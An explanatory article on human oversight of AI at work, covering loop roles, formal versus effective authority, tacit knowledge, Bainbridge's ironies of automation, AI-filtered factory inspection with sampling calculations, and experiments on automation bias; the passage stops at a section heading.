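# Human oversight of AI at work and the preservation of tacit knowledge

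## Human oversight, algorithmic management and tacit knowledge

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's behavior or its effects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition, which fits many current jobs in which software proposes, sorts or scores and an employee confirms. The value of that confirmation depends on the conditions of the job and on the employee's skill. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. People mostly acquire it by doing the work that the software now does.

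Suppose an inspector checks pump housings at the end of a machining line. Image-recognition software has drawn a box round a dark line in the photograph of one housing and labelled it a crack, but she thinks it is a coolant stain. On screen, she can either confirm the label, which scraps the part, or override it, which means deciding to depart from the software's recommendation. If she confirms it although everything she can see suggests otherwise, she shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also describe the opposite error, in which people reject correct results because they trust the machine too little or themselves too much.

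### In, on and over the loop

The inspector with the two buttons is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision the machine prepares. A human on the loop monitors a machine that acts by itself, and may step in. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), define the difference by cause and effect. With a human in the loop, the process yields no decision until the person contributes. With a human on the loop, the process reaches a decision by default, and the person can only prevent, modify or override it. The difference at any workstation therefore depends on what happens if the person does nothing. The inspector is in the loop if the housings pile up, but on the loop if the software scraps the part after ten seconds without a click, even if the manual describes her role differently. Someone who works beside a cobot, a collaborative robot built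 to work in the same space as people, is also on the loop if the arm keeps moving until somebody presses stop.

Humans on the loop can also intervene after the AI system has acted. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read students' conversations with an AI system afterwards and give feedback on its answers.

The person over the loop sets the goals and reviews the totals. In the pump factory this is the quality manager, who decides how many good housings the plant will scrap to catch one cracked one, and who reads the monthly figures. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a person in this position learns late of harm in an individual case, because they look at aggregate performance.

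The errors people can catch depend on their role. In an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves an AI agent's high-level plan cannot catch a faulty detail in one of its steps. Similarly, the quality manager never sees the coolant stain, and the inspector may never learn that the software misreads stains on every shift. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight in layers. Someone on the spot monitors, decides and intervenes, and escalates risks that an operator cannot address, for instance to the developers. The inspector can override the same mistake each time it appears, but only someone who can adjust the software can stop it from recurring.

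None of these labels specifies which cases reach the person. In a filtered review, the machine chooses them. If X-ray software in a factory decides which parts an inspector checks, for example, she may be in the loop for every part she sees but have no say over the rest. The labels also don't specify whose judgment it is. Baum and Laux distinguish overseers who form their own view independently from those whose view is partly shaped by how the machine presents the case. An inspector who looks at the housing before the screen forms her view independently, but if she sees the red box first, she already knows where to look and what to look for. *Humanwashing* (2026) goes further and argues that describing a person as in, on or next to the loop conveys little about who actually controls what.

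### Formal and effective authority

The override button gives the inspector formal authority, the right on paper to make or overturn the final decision. Effective authority is the ability to use that right. According to *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a reviewer needs expertise, time, evidence, power over the outcome and protection by the organisation. On the line, the inspector needs to have seen enough cracks to recognise one, to have, say, forty seconds for each housing rather than four, and to be able to pick the part up and wipe it rather than rely on a photograph. Her override needs to release the part, not just add a comment to a file while the part is scrapped, and her supervisor must not hold the number of overrides against her. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer lacks the practical capacity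 for independent judgment.

Sterz and colleagues reach a similar list by supposing that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk and asking what a person needs in order to do that reliably. The person must have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. If the stop button is broken, or the workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default, the overseer has only what they call "pseudo-options". Self-control covers attention as well as will, so a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander does not meet this condition, however conscientious the employee. The requirement about intentions is a useful addition to Kasneci and Kasneci's list, because an inspector on piece rates may have the knowledge, time and power to check the housings properly and still mainly want to finish them quickly.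 Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If so, an employer who withholds them from a reviewer cannot fairly blame the reviewer for the machine's mistakes.

Both lists come from argument and from reviews of earlier research, and neither work measures how much each condition contributes. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that an organisation could test its reviewers' power by timing reviews, inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, and checking afterwards whether anyone was able to alter an outcome. The share of outputs that reviewers approve unchanged is weak evidence by itself, because a high share could mean either that the system is very accurate or that the review is a formality. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU's AI Act counts the ability to disregard, override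 and reverse outputs as part of effective oversight.

### Algorithmic management and how common it is

Software also prepares decisions about the inspector, which a supervisor then confirms. The software may set her shifts, time her work and rank her against the inspector on the next line. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to fully or partly perform managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) write in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that algorithmic management extends in some workplaces to pay and recommendations for discipline. They find that EU law covers only parts of it.

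How common algorithmic management is depends heavily on how it is defined. The highest figures come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said that their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The survey listed fifteen such tools, ranging from software that allocates work schedules to software that tracks a worker's fatigue or the tone of a phone call, and none of them has to involve AI. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition.

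The totals understate how much intensity of use varies. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools, whereas most Japanese firms that use any tools use only one type. In the four European countries, tools that instruct workers (69%) or monitor them (67%) are about twice as common as tools that evaluate them (35%).

The European Commission published lower figures on 14 October 2026, from a Flash Eurobarometer poll. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies polled use AI or algorithmic management, and that another 21% plan to. The 42% includes firms that use AI only to deal with customers, so it does not measure algorithmic management alone. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36%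 of users apply the technology to monitoring performance and productivity. This must be a share of users rather than of all firms, because the matching figure for customer service, 47%, is larger than the share of firms that use the technology at all. Software would then monitor performance in about 15% of the companies polled. Most users described their use as limited and experimental.

Of the companies, 90% say that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions are fully automated. These answers concern formal authority, so an employer could give them truthfully even if a supervisor approved every shift plan the software produced without having time to read one. The responses of managers surveyed by the OECD give some reason for suspicion. Among those whose firms use such tools, 28% reported that accountability is unclear when a decision turns out wrong, and 27% reported an inability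 to follow the software's logic.

### Tacit knowledge

The inspector's conviction that she is looking at a stain is useful only if such convictions are usually right, and she may be unable to explain its basis. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had a slogan for this, quoted in *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) as "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins, who began in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, has since tried to make the idea more precise. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to why it goes unspoken.

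Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because somebody is keeping it secret or nobody has realized that a newcomer needs it. For instance, everyone on the early shift might know that the maintenance crew changes the coolant on Mondays and that the first housings afterwards come out streaked, but nobody thinks to tell the new inspector or the firm that trains the camera software. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. Collins (2001) observes that a visitor to a laboratory can even pick up an important habit without either side noticing. Once people notice such knowledge, they can write it down piece by piece.

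Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle or a fitter's feel for when a bolt is about to strip. Collins holds that this kind, too, can in principle become explicit, since he counts explaining it scientifically and building a machine that does it among the ways of making it explicit. Reading about the mechanics of balance still does not teach anyone to ride. Engineers can measure how a bolt's resistance changes and build a wrench that stops in time, but the wrench does not give a new fitter the feel.

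Collective tacit knowledge concerns how a group does things and what it will accept. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how much variation in the finished product is tolerable. The inspector makes the same sort of judgment when she passes a scratched housing because this customer mounts it out of sight, though she would scrap it for another customer. Such standards shift with customers, complaints and materials, and a person keeps up with them by taking part. As Taber (2013) explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins locates this knowledge in society, not in the individual. In Collins's view, it is also the only kind of tacit knowledge that nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee". He thinks a scientific breakthrough might change this, but small steps from present knowledge will not. Large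 language models, which arrived after Collins wrote this, pick up a great deal of social convention from text, so his forecast is now more doubtful than his classification.

A single skilled act usually draws on all these kinds of tacit knowledge at once. They feel alike to someone who lacks them, because the way to learn each is to spend time with someone who knows. An interviewer could probably record what a veteran inspector knows about the Monday coolant, but would have more trouble capturing the inspector's sense of which scratches will pass.

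### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

If effective authority requires expertise, and expertise comes from practice, then a machine that takes over the practice weakens the person who is supposed to correct it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator must then do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, monitor the rest, and take over when the automation fails.

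Taking over an automated process requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may have become inexperienced again. This loss of skill through lack of practice is called deskilling. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the task demands more skill than normal. An operator called to an emergency also has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this.

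Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, since people retrieve best what they use often. More seriously, people develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and classroom theory does not stick without practical exercises. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Beginners fail to acquire such skills when a machine takes over the work that would have taught them. Unlike deskilled veterans, who can recover some skill through practice, they have none to recover. A company that tries out new software with its veterans will not see this problem for years.

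Monitoring is no easier, since Bainbridge notes from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls monitoring "an impossible task" on logical grounds. A computer that follows fully specified rules decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no one can check it in real time, and the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgment can be trusted.

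The pump inspector is in a somewhat better position. Software that has learned from example photographs contains no written rules for her to check, but she can check its output by looking at the housing herself. This works only as long as she can still tell a stain from a crack.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper that reasons from earlier studies of operators and pilots. Bainbridge did not follow any group of workers to measure what they lost. The paper recommends letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that suggestion is "laughable", giving them a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies more than set responses. Operators get practice on the job if alarms go off throughout the day, but almost none if the system hardly ever fails. Bainbridge therefore concludes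 that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

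## X-ray inspection in a factory: the AI chooses what the inspector checks

The pump inspector looks at every housing, whatever the software has drawn on the photograph, but in a German factory that makes switching parts and circuit breakers, software also determines which parts an inspector tests. *Artificial intelligence-based system for product inspection in manufacturing* (2023), by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), describes the factory without naming it. The case is one of eleven for which the agency interviewed people at companies that use AI or advanced robots.

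Inspection at the factory begins with an optical test, in which a camera and a PC examine each part's solder points and flag apparent errors. The factory used this test before it introduced AI, but some of the flags were false alarms, and each false alarm led to a long manual test that required an inspector's close concentration. The factory therefore added an AI system that estimates whether a flag marks a real error, using data from earlier production and X-ray images of solder points that are hard to see. If an error is likely, the part goes to a separate workstation, where an inspector tests it and confirms or dismisses the AI's assessment. If a false alarm is likely, nobody tests the part by hand.

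In this filtered review, the inspector makes the final decision only on the parts that the AI sends her. She can examine those parts directly instead of relying on the AI's reading of an image, but she does not review the parts it clears. EU-OSHA classes the system as assisting the worker rather than replacing her, which is accurate for the parts she receives but not for the cleared parts, where the AI has replaced her.

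### A worked example

EU-OSHA gives no error rates for the system, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 100 are faulty. The optical test flags 95 of the faulty parts and 495 good ones. The AI then clears 396 of the flagged good parts and 4 of the flagged faulty ones.

| Route | Good parts | Faulty parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical test raises no flag | 9,405 | 5 | 9,410 |
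| AI clears the flag | 396 | 4 | 400 |
| Inspector tests the part | 99 | 91 | 190 |
| All parts | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Without the AI, the inspector would test all 590 flagged parts. Now she tests 190, and four faulty parts she would have tested go on to the next stage of production. Another five faulty parts go on because the optical test never flagged them, but this would have happened without the AI too.

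Engineers who build such filters measure their slip rate and volume reduction. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, use "slip" for a faulty item that the filter clears. The slip rate is the share of flagged faulty items that the filter clears, here 4 out of 95, or 4.2%. The volume reduction is the share of false alarms that it removes, here 396 out of 495, or 80%. A more lenient cut-off for clearing parts raises both. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reviews studies in which a second stage of this kind greatly reduced false alarms, and warns that overly aggressive filtering may suppress genuine defects.

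The four slips are not necessarily four extra mistakes, because an inspector who checks 590 parts may miss some faults herself. False alarms can also be far more common than in the example. Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield* reports that 97.5% of the circuit boards flagged at its plant in Rastatt were fine. The plant's head of process and technology says this causes "alarm fatigue", meaning that operators who see one false alarm after another become more likely to approve a faulty board. The source is marketing for Siemens' own filter and gives no error rate for the operators, but the mechanism is plausible. In the invented example, an inspector who used to catch 90% of the faulty parts she tested would have to catch 94% of them after the change for the factory to catch as many faulty parts as before. The factory would have to measure whether fewer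 checks improve her attention that much.

### When production changes

A filter that works well at first may become less accurate over time. Pfab and Rothering tested this with records from a Siemens circuit-board line in Bavaria, where a filter would sit between the optical test and the manual station, much as in EU-OSHA's case. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) lists every solder point that the line's optical test flagged over 132 days, with the operator's verdict on each. Of the 440,274 flagged points, 4,622 (about 1%) were true defects.

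Pfab and Rothering built their filters on the first half of the recording. They wanted a slip rate of at most 1% and a volume reduction of at least 40%, which they describe as realistic shop-floor requirements. Two filters met both targets on average in tests on randomly chosen data from that half. The researchers then simulated deployment by running these two filters on five consecutive slices of the second half. One filter's slip rate was between 5% and 9% in every slice, and the other's was between 10% and 15%. The volume reduction stayed near or above the 40% target throughout.

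A factory with either filter would have noticed the saved labour but not the slips. Pfab and Rothering blame changes in production over time, which a random split of old data hides. The exact rates are uncertain because no factory ran these filters and the operators' verdicts contain an unknown share of mistakes. But the gap between 1% and 5% or more is large enough to show that a good result before installation is weak evidence about later months. Pfab and Rothering also point out that monitoring the filter requires human verdicts on the items it clears, which are the verdicts the filter is meant to eliminate. They suggest random sampling as a simple remedy.

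### Random checks of cleared parts

More careful inspection of the parts the inspector receives cannot replace such sampling. She might find 91 faults among her 190 parts whether the AI had wrongly cleared four others or forty. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that passes some items to reviewers and withholds the rest, such as a program that selects documents for lawyers to read. No number of verdicts on the selected items can establish a useful limit on what the filter missed, so somebody has to check a sample of the withheld items.

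In the example, 4 of the 400 cleared parts are faulty, or 1%. If the factory tests randomly chosen cleared parts by hand, each has a 99% chance of being good, and the chance that *n* checks all turn up good parts is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 37% after 100 checks and 13% after 200, and it first falls below 5% at 299. A factory therefore needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault when 1% of cleared parts are faulty.

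This calculation assumes a continuing stream of parts. If the factory made only this batch, 211 checks would be enough, because each good part the inspector removes makes the remaining faults easier to find. But those checks would use up more than half of the labour that the AI saved. Testing 30 cleared parts from each of ten batches takes less work per batch, raising the inspector's load from 190 parts to 220, still far below 590. This plan takes longer, however, and by the end of the tenth batch the AI will have cleared about 40 faulty parts, of which the checks will have caught three on average.

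If 300 checks find no fault, the factory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared parts are faulty. If they find one, the rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%, so the factory knows that some faulty parts get cleared, but not how many. Rarer faults take proportionally more checks, about 3,000 if one cleared part in a thousand is faulty. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that under any auditing scheme, the number of checks has to grow with the number of unreviewed parts divided by the number of misses the audit is meant to rule out.

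A low percentage can mislead as well. The four faulty parts in the example are 1% of the cleared parts but 4.2% of the faulty parts that the optical test flagged. The calculation also assumes that the manual test catches every fault. If the inspector overlooks one fault in five, 373 checks are needed instead of 299. Finally, checking cleared parts cannot find the five faulty parts that the optical test never flagged. These are only about one in 1,900 of the unflagged parts, so finding one with the same confidence would take more than 5,600 checks of unflagged parts.

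EU-OSHA describes no random checks at the German factory. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) reports that the physics laboratory CERN uses them in a similar arrangement. Inspectors there look for scratches and dust in microscope images of silicon sensors for a particle detector. Software now selects the suspicious images, which reduces the number the inspectors have to check by about 85%, but the laboratory mixes 10% of the images that the software classifies as normal into the set the inspectors see.

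Grönroos and colleagues give a second reason for the mixing, besides catching missed defects. If inspectors saw only suspicious images, they would tend to approve every one as defective and trust the software. The inspector at the German workstation is in this position, since every part on her bench is there because the AI suspects it. (How often people notice a machine's errors is the subject of the next section.)

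To evaluate the software, Grönroos and colleagues had people label all 5,030 images from fifteen sensors. The software had missed 12 of roughly 470 defective images, or 2.5%. Ten of these showed light scratches or small dust particles, and two showed kinds of defect that were new to the software. If the 10% sample is random, it has about a 72% chance of including at least one of the twelve. A sample of that size is a reasonable way to detect that the software is missing defects, but it would not catch most of them.

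The design proposed in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) would also let inspectors choose some cases themselves. Inspectors would respond to the system's alerts but could also call up any result for a spot check, and a timeline would show when people had overridden the AI. The design draws on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology providers, but nobody has yet tested it in a factory.

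### What changed for the inspectors

Inspectors at the German factory do the same task as before, but less often. EU-OSHA reports that they spend considerably less time at a screen and take more frequent screen breaks. The interviewees associated this with better concentration, less mental strain and fewer errors. Inspectors can also spend the time they save on other tasks, and EU-OSHA describes this control over their time as the most noticeable change.

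Their control over the AI is much more limited. Any employee can propose automating a task, and a works council officer, who represents the employees, sits on the project team. Operators attend the safety check of a new system, where they can give feedback and exercise a veto. The veto concerns whether the system is safe to start, and doesn't let inspectors decide which parts it clears in daily use. Once the factory has fully introduced a system, its use is mandatory. Operators can still suggest improvements, but only trained technology experts, who include some of the operators, may make adjustments.

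The evidence for these findings is thin. EU-OSHA held up to five interviews per case, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, and across its cases it interviewed managers, safety engineers and works councillors as well as operators. The company had only recently installed the X-ray system. It also develops automation and presents the factory as a possible model for others, so it has a reason to speak well of the results. The reduction in screen time is easy to believe because it follows almost directly from the smaller number of tests. The reduction in errors is harder to assess, because EU-OSHA publishes no error counts from before or after the change, and an error on a cleared part might never be discovered.

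### Practice for experts and beginners

EU-OSHA expects experienced inspectors to keep their skill because they still carry out the full test whenever the AI reports a likely error. It adds that inexperienced workers could find the skill "rather challenging" to acquire. Both are expectations, since nobody tested the inspectors' skill and the system was too new for any loss of skill to show.

The invented example suggests why the two groups might differ. The inspector still sees 91 of the 95 faulty parts, so a veteran gets nearly as much practice with real faults as before. But the number of harmless parts she checks falls from 495 to 99, and these are presumably the ones that look most like faults. A beginner who has to learn how much a good solder joint can vary loses most of the easy examples, and needs about three batches to handle as many parts as a predecessor did in one. The beginner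 may also form a false idea of how common faults are in the factory, because almost half the parts inspectors check are now faulty, up from about 16%. Random checks would bring back some of the ordinary parts. A later section on surgical trainees covers how beginners learn when a machine changes the work.

### The inspectors' verdicts as training data

Each time an inspector confirms or dismisses a flag, she produces a labelled example that the software could learn from. EU-OSHA reports that the German system's precision improves over time, but does not describe inspectors teaching it. EU-OSHA's *Advanced robotic automation*, which compares the eleven cases, explains that developers train such systems before use and sometimes update them later, but not while they are running.

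*Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments* (Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues, University of Groningen, 2021) makes correcting and teaching the model part of the worker's intended role. The researchers used 400 photographs of Philips consumer products, half of them good and half bad, and trained an image-recognition network on 200. They then added ten newly labelled images of each class, as a worker might. The false-negative rate fell from 20.4% to 2.4%, and the false-positive rate fell from 6.1% to zero. When they instead added the twenty images on which the network had done worst, the false-negative rate was zero and the false-positive rate was 2.9%. No workers took part, since the researchers emulated the labelling. There were only about a hundred test images, so a few photographs could account for much of the improvement. The results support trying the idea, but they don't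 show how well tired or hurried inspectors would teach the model.

CERN's results come from real production. After people labelled new defects, Grönroos and colleagues retrained part of their software on about twice as many examples. On a separate test set, the share of the 136 defective images that it missed fell from 5.2% to 3.7%, a difference of two images. False alarms on the 754 normal images fell by about 21, which is firmer evidence of an improvement.

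*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) proposes a way for an inspector to correct the software without a specialist. The detector stores small image patches from good products and raises an alarm when part of a new image differs too much from all of them. If the inspector marks an alarm as false, the program adds the unfamiliar patches from that image to the store, and the change takes effect at once. When the detector started with only ten good examples of a product, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap between it and a fully trained detector, and they improved results significantly in 12 of the 15 product categories in a standard test collection. An inspector with this tool could stop a recurring false alarm herself, which the inspector in the German factory cannot do.

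The inspector's influence over the program also makes her mistakes more serious. If she marks a cracked part as good, the program will store the crack as an example of normal appearance and may accept similar cracks later. Abbas and colleagues simulated the inspector's answers from the correct labels, so their results do not include such mistakes. They expect mislabelling to do the most harm when the program has few stored examples.

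Almost all of the improvement came from correcting false alarms, and correcting missed defects had practically no effect. The imbalance would be even greater if the inspector saw only the parts the AI flagged, because she could not correct its mistakes on faulty parts it had cleared. Software that learns only from her verdicts could raise fewer false alarms over time while still missing the same faults. Random checks of the cleared parts would supply some of the missing examples.

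*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes inspectors at a US national laboratory who entered defects and accept-or-reject decisions in a spreadsheet, which did not record where a defect was or why the inspector made the decision. The researchers built a tool that lets inspectors mark defects on the image. The marks record where an expert looked and let colleagues compare their judgments, though much of what makes something count as a defect may still go unrecorded.

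### A plant where the human check disappeared

EU-OSHA's *Robotic system for palletising and depalletising products* (2023), another of the eleven cases, describes a robot at a Danish manufacturer that moves parts from pallets onto boards for the next machine. A worker used to check that every part was in the right place, but a camera system with AI now does all of this checking. People supervise the equipment and step in when the system reports an error it cannot handle. EU-OSHA classes this as substitution. Interviewees estimated that manual work had fallen from nearly all of production to around 20%, and the company has been able to reduce night shifts.

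The loss of the human check matters less here than it would for solder joints. The company does not consider the change deskilling, because a person could relearn how to place the parts fairly quickly. Its engineers also provoked failures to see whether the system would catch them, and EU-OSHA reports that it performed well. Such tests are quicker than random checks because nobody has to wait for a rare fault to occur. But they cover only the failures the engineers think of, while random checks can also find faults nobody expected, like the two new kinds of defect at CERN.

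## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's mistakes

The engineers in Denmark tested a machine by provoking failures. Researchers test the people who review machines in much the same way, by giving them cases with known answers, including some the machine gets wrong. They can compare how well the person does alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well the person does with the machine's advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did no better than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. If software outperforms an inspector, her review may therefore make the final result worse than the software's own, even if the software helps her do better than she would alone.

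### Inspectors and radiologists with and without heatmaps

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 employees of a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, who had almost 14 years of work experience on average. Each employee judged the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect, in at most 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score. The others also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

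Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards a worker approves and the share of defective boards the worker rejects. Someone who approves everything scores 50%, however rare defects are. The AI alone scored 95.6%. Workers who saw only the AI's score for each board reached 88.6%, so their review made the result worse. Workers who also saw heatmaps reached 96.3%, and 73% of them beat the AI. The heatmap group caught 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the other group. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

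The same researchers gave 113 radiologists in the United States 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. This AI was weaker, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. Radiologists who saw only the AI's score reached 79.1%, while those who also saw heatmaps reached 83.8%. Both groups took between ten and eleven seconds per image.

No one in either experiment worked without AI, so the experiments did not measure how much the AI helped. Defects and lesions appeared in 14% of the images, a higher rate than in ordinary work, which may have kept people more alert.

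### Right and wrong overrides

Senoner and colleagues report how often each group made right overrides, which correct a wrong AI output, and wrong overrides, which replace a correct one. Their accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five images in each experiment. The table converts the override rates into the average number of images per person.

| Group | AI alone correct | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct after review |
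|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, score only (200 images) | 195 | 4.3 | 12.7 | 186.6 |
| Inspectors, heatmap (200 images) | 195 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 197.1 |
| Radiologists, score only (50 images) | 45 | 2.9 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Radiologists, heatmap (50 images) | 45 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 39.5 |

Inspectors who saw only the score overrode 17 outputs on average, while those with heatmaps overrode fewer than eight. The score-only group did worse, although a manager who took frequent overrides as a sign of independent judgment would prefer it. There were only five errors to correct, so on average at least 12 of its 17 overrides were wrong. A lower override rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Five overrides could correct all five errors, leaving all 200 boards correctly judged, or reverse five correct results, leaving 190.

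Giving a reviewer the final say raises accuracy only if the reviewer's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose the AI is correct in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer overrules a share *r* of its wrong outputs and a share *w* of its correct ones. In a yes-or-no decision, review helps if (1 − *a*) × *r* is greater than *a* × *w*. The factory's AI was correct 39 times as often as it was wrong, so an inspector had to be more than 39 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one. Inspectors with heatmaps were about 69 times as likely, but those with only the score were about 13 times as likely. The radiologists had to be nine times as likely, and neither group of them reached three times. The required ratio rises as an AI improves, reaching 99 when the AI is correct 99% of the time, so a reviewer whose judgment stays the same can go from improving the results to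 harming them.

This count weights all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Radiologists in both groups found 90% of the lesions, while the AI found 71%. With heatmaps, the average radiologist found about one more lesion than the AI and raised about seven more false alarms. A hospital might accept that tradeoff if a false alarm leads to a second scan and a missed lesion could be cancer. Balanced accuracy gives the few images with lesions as much weight as all the others together, so the radiologists with heatmaps scored slightly higher on it than the AI despite judging fewer images correctly.

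### Deliberately wrong advice

Five errors are too few to show how people respond to bad advice, so other researchers have added more. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose recommendations contained no errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored only about 62% on the three with errors.

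In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The residents recommended the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Almost all of the drop came from residents in their first three years, whose rate fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The rate for more advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

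Neither experiment had a group without AI, so they show that people do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they do worse than with no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes that comparison. Clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time with an inaccurate AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. They chose the scans so that the AI marked at least one false aneurysm in half of them. The share of real aneurysms that the radiologists found rose from 88% alone to 97% with the AI. But the three least experienced readers confidently dismissed 63% of the false findings when working alone and only 23%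 when the AI had marked them. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of 30 such findings with the AI, up from nine without it. The three most experienced readers dismissed 63% either way.

Experience does not always fully protect people from a machine's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

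Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings because of possible legal consequences, even when they doubted that there was an aneurysm. More skill would not remove this pressure. They had the formal authority and the knowledge to dismiss a finding, but effective authority also requires freedom from penalty, which they lacked.

People may also defer to any earlier opinion, not only a machine's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the correct decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a colleague (85.0%), because the AI's first opinions included more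 false alarms.

The amount of automation bias found in an experiment also depends on which answers are counted as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) first counted over-reliance on AI in 15.6% of trials, using the labels that came with a set of medical images. Removing ambiguous images reduced the figure to 11.4%, and replacing the labels with radiologists' independent judgments reduced it further to 7.8%. This suggests that some participants who seemed to accept the AI's mistakes were probably right.

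### Explanations

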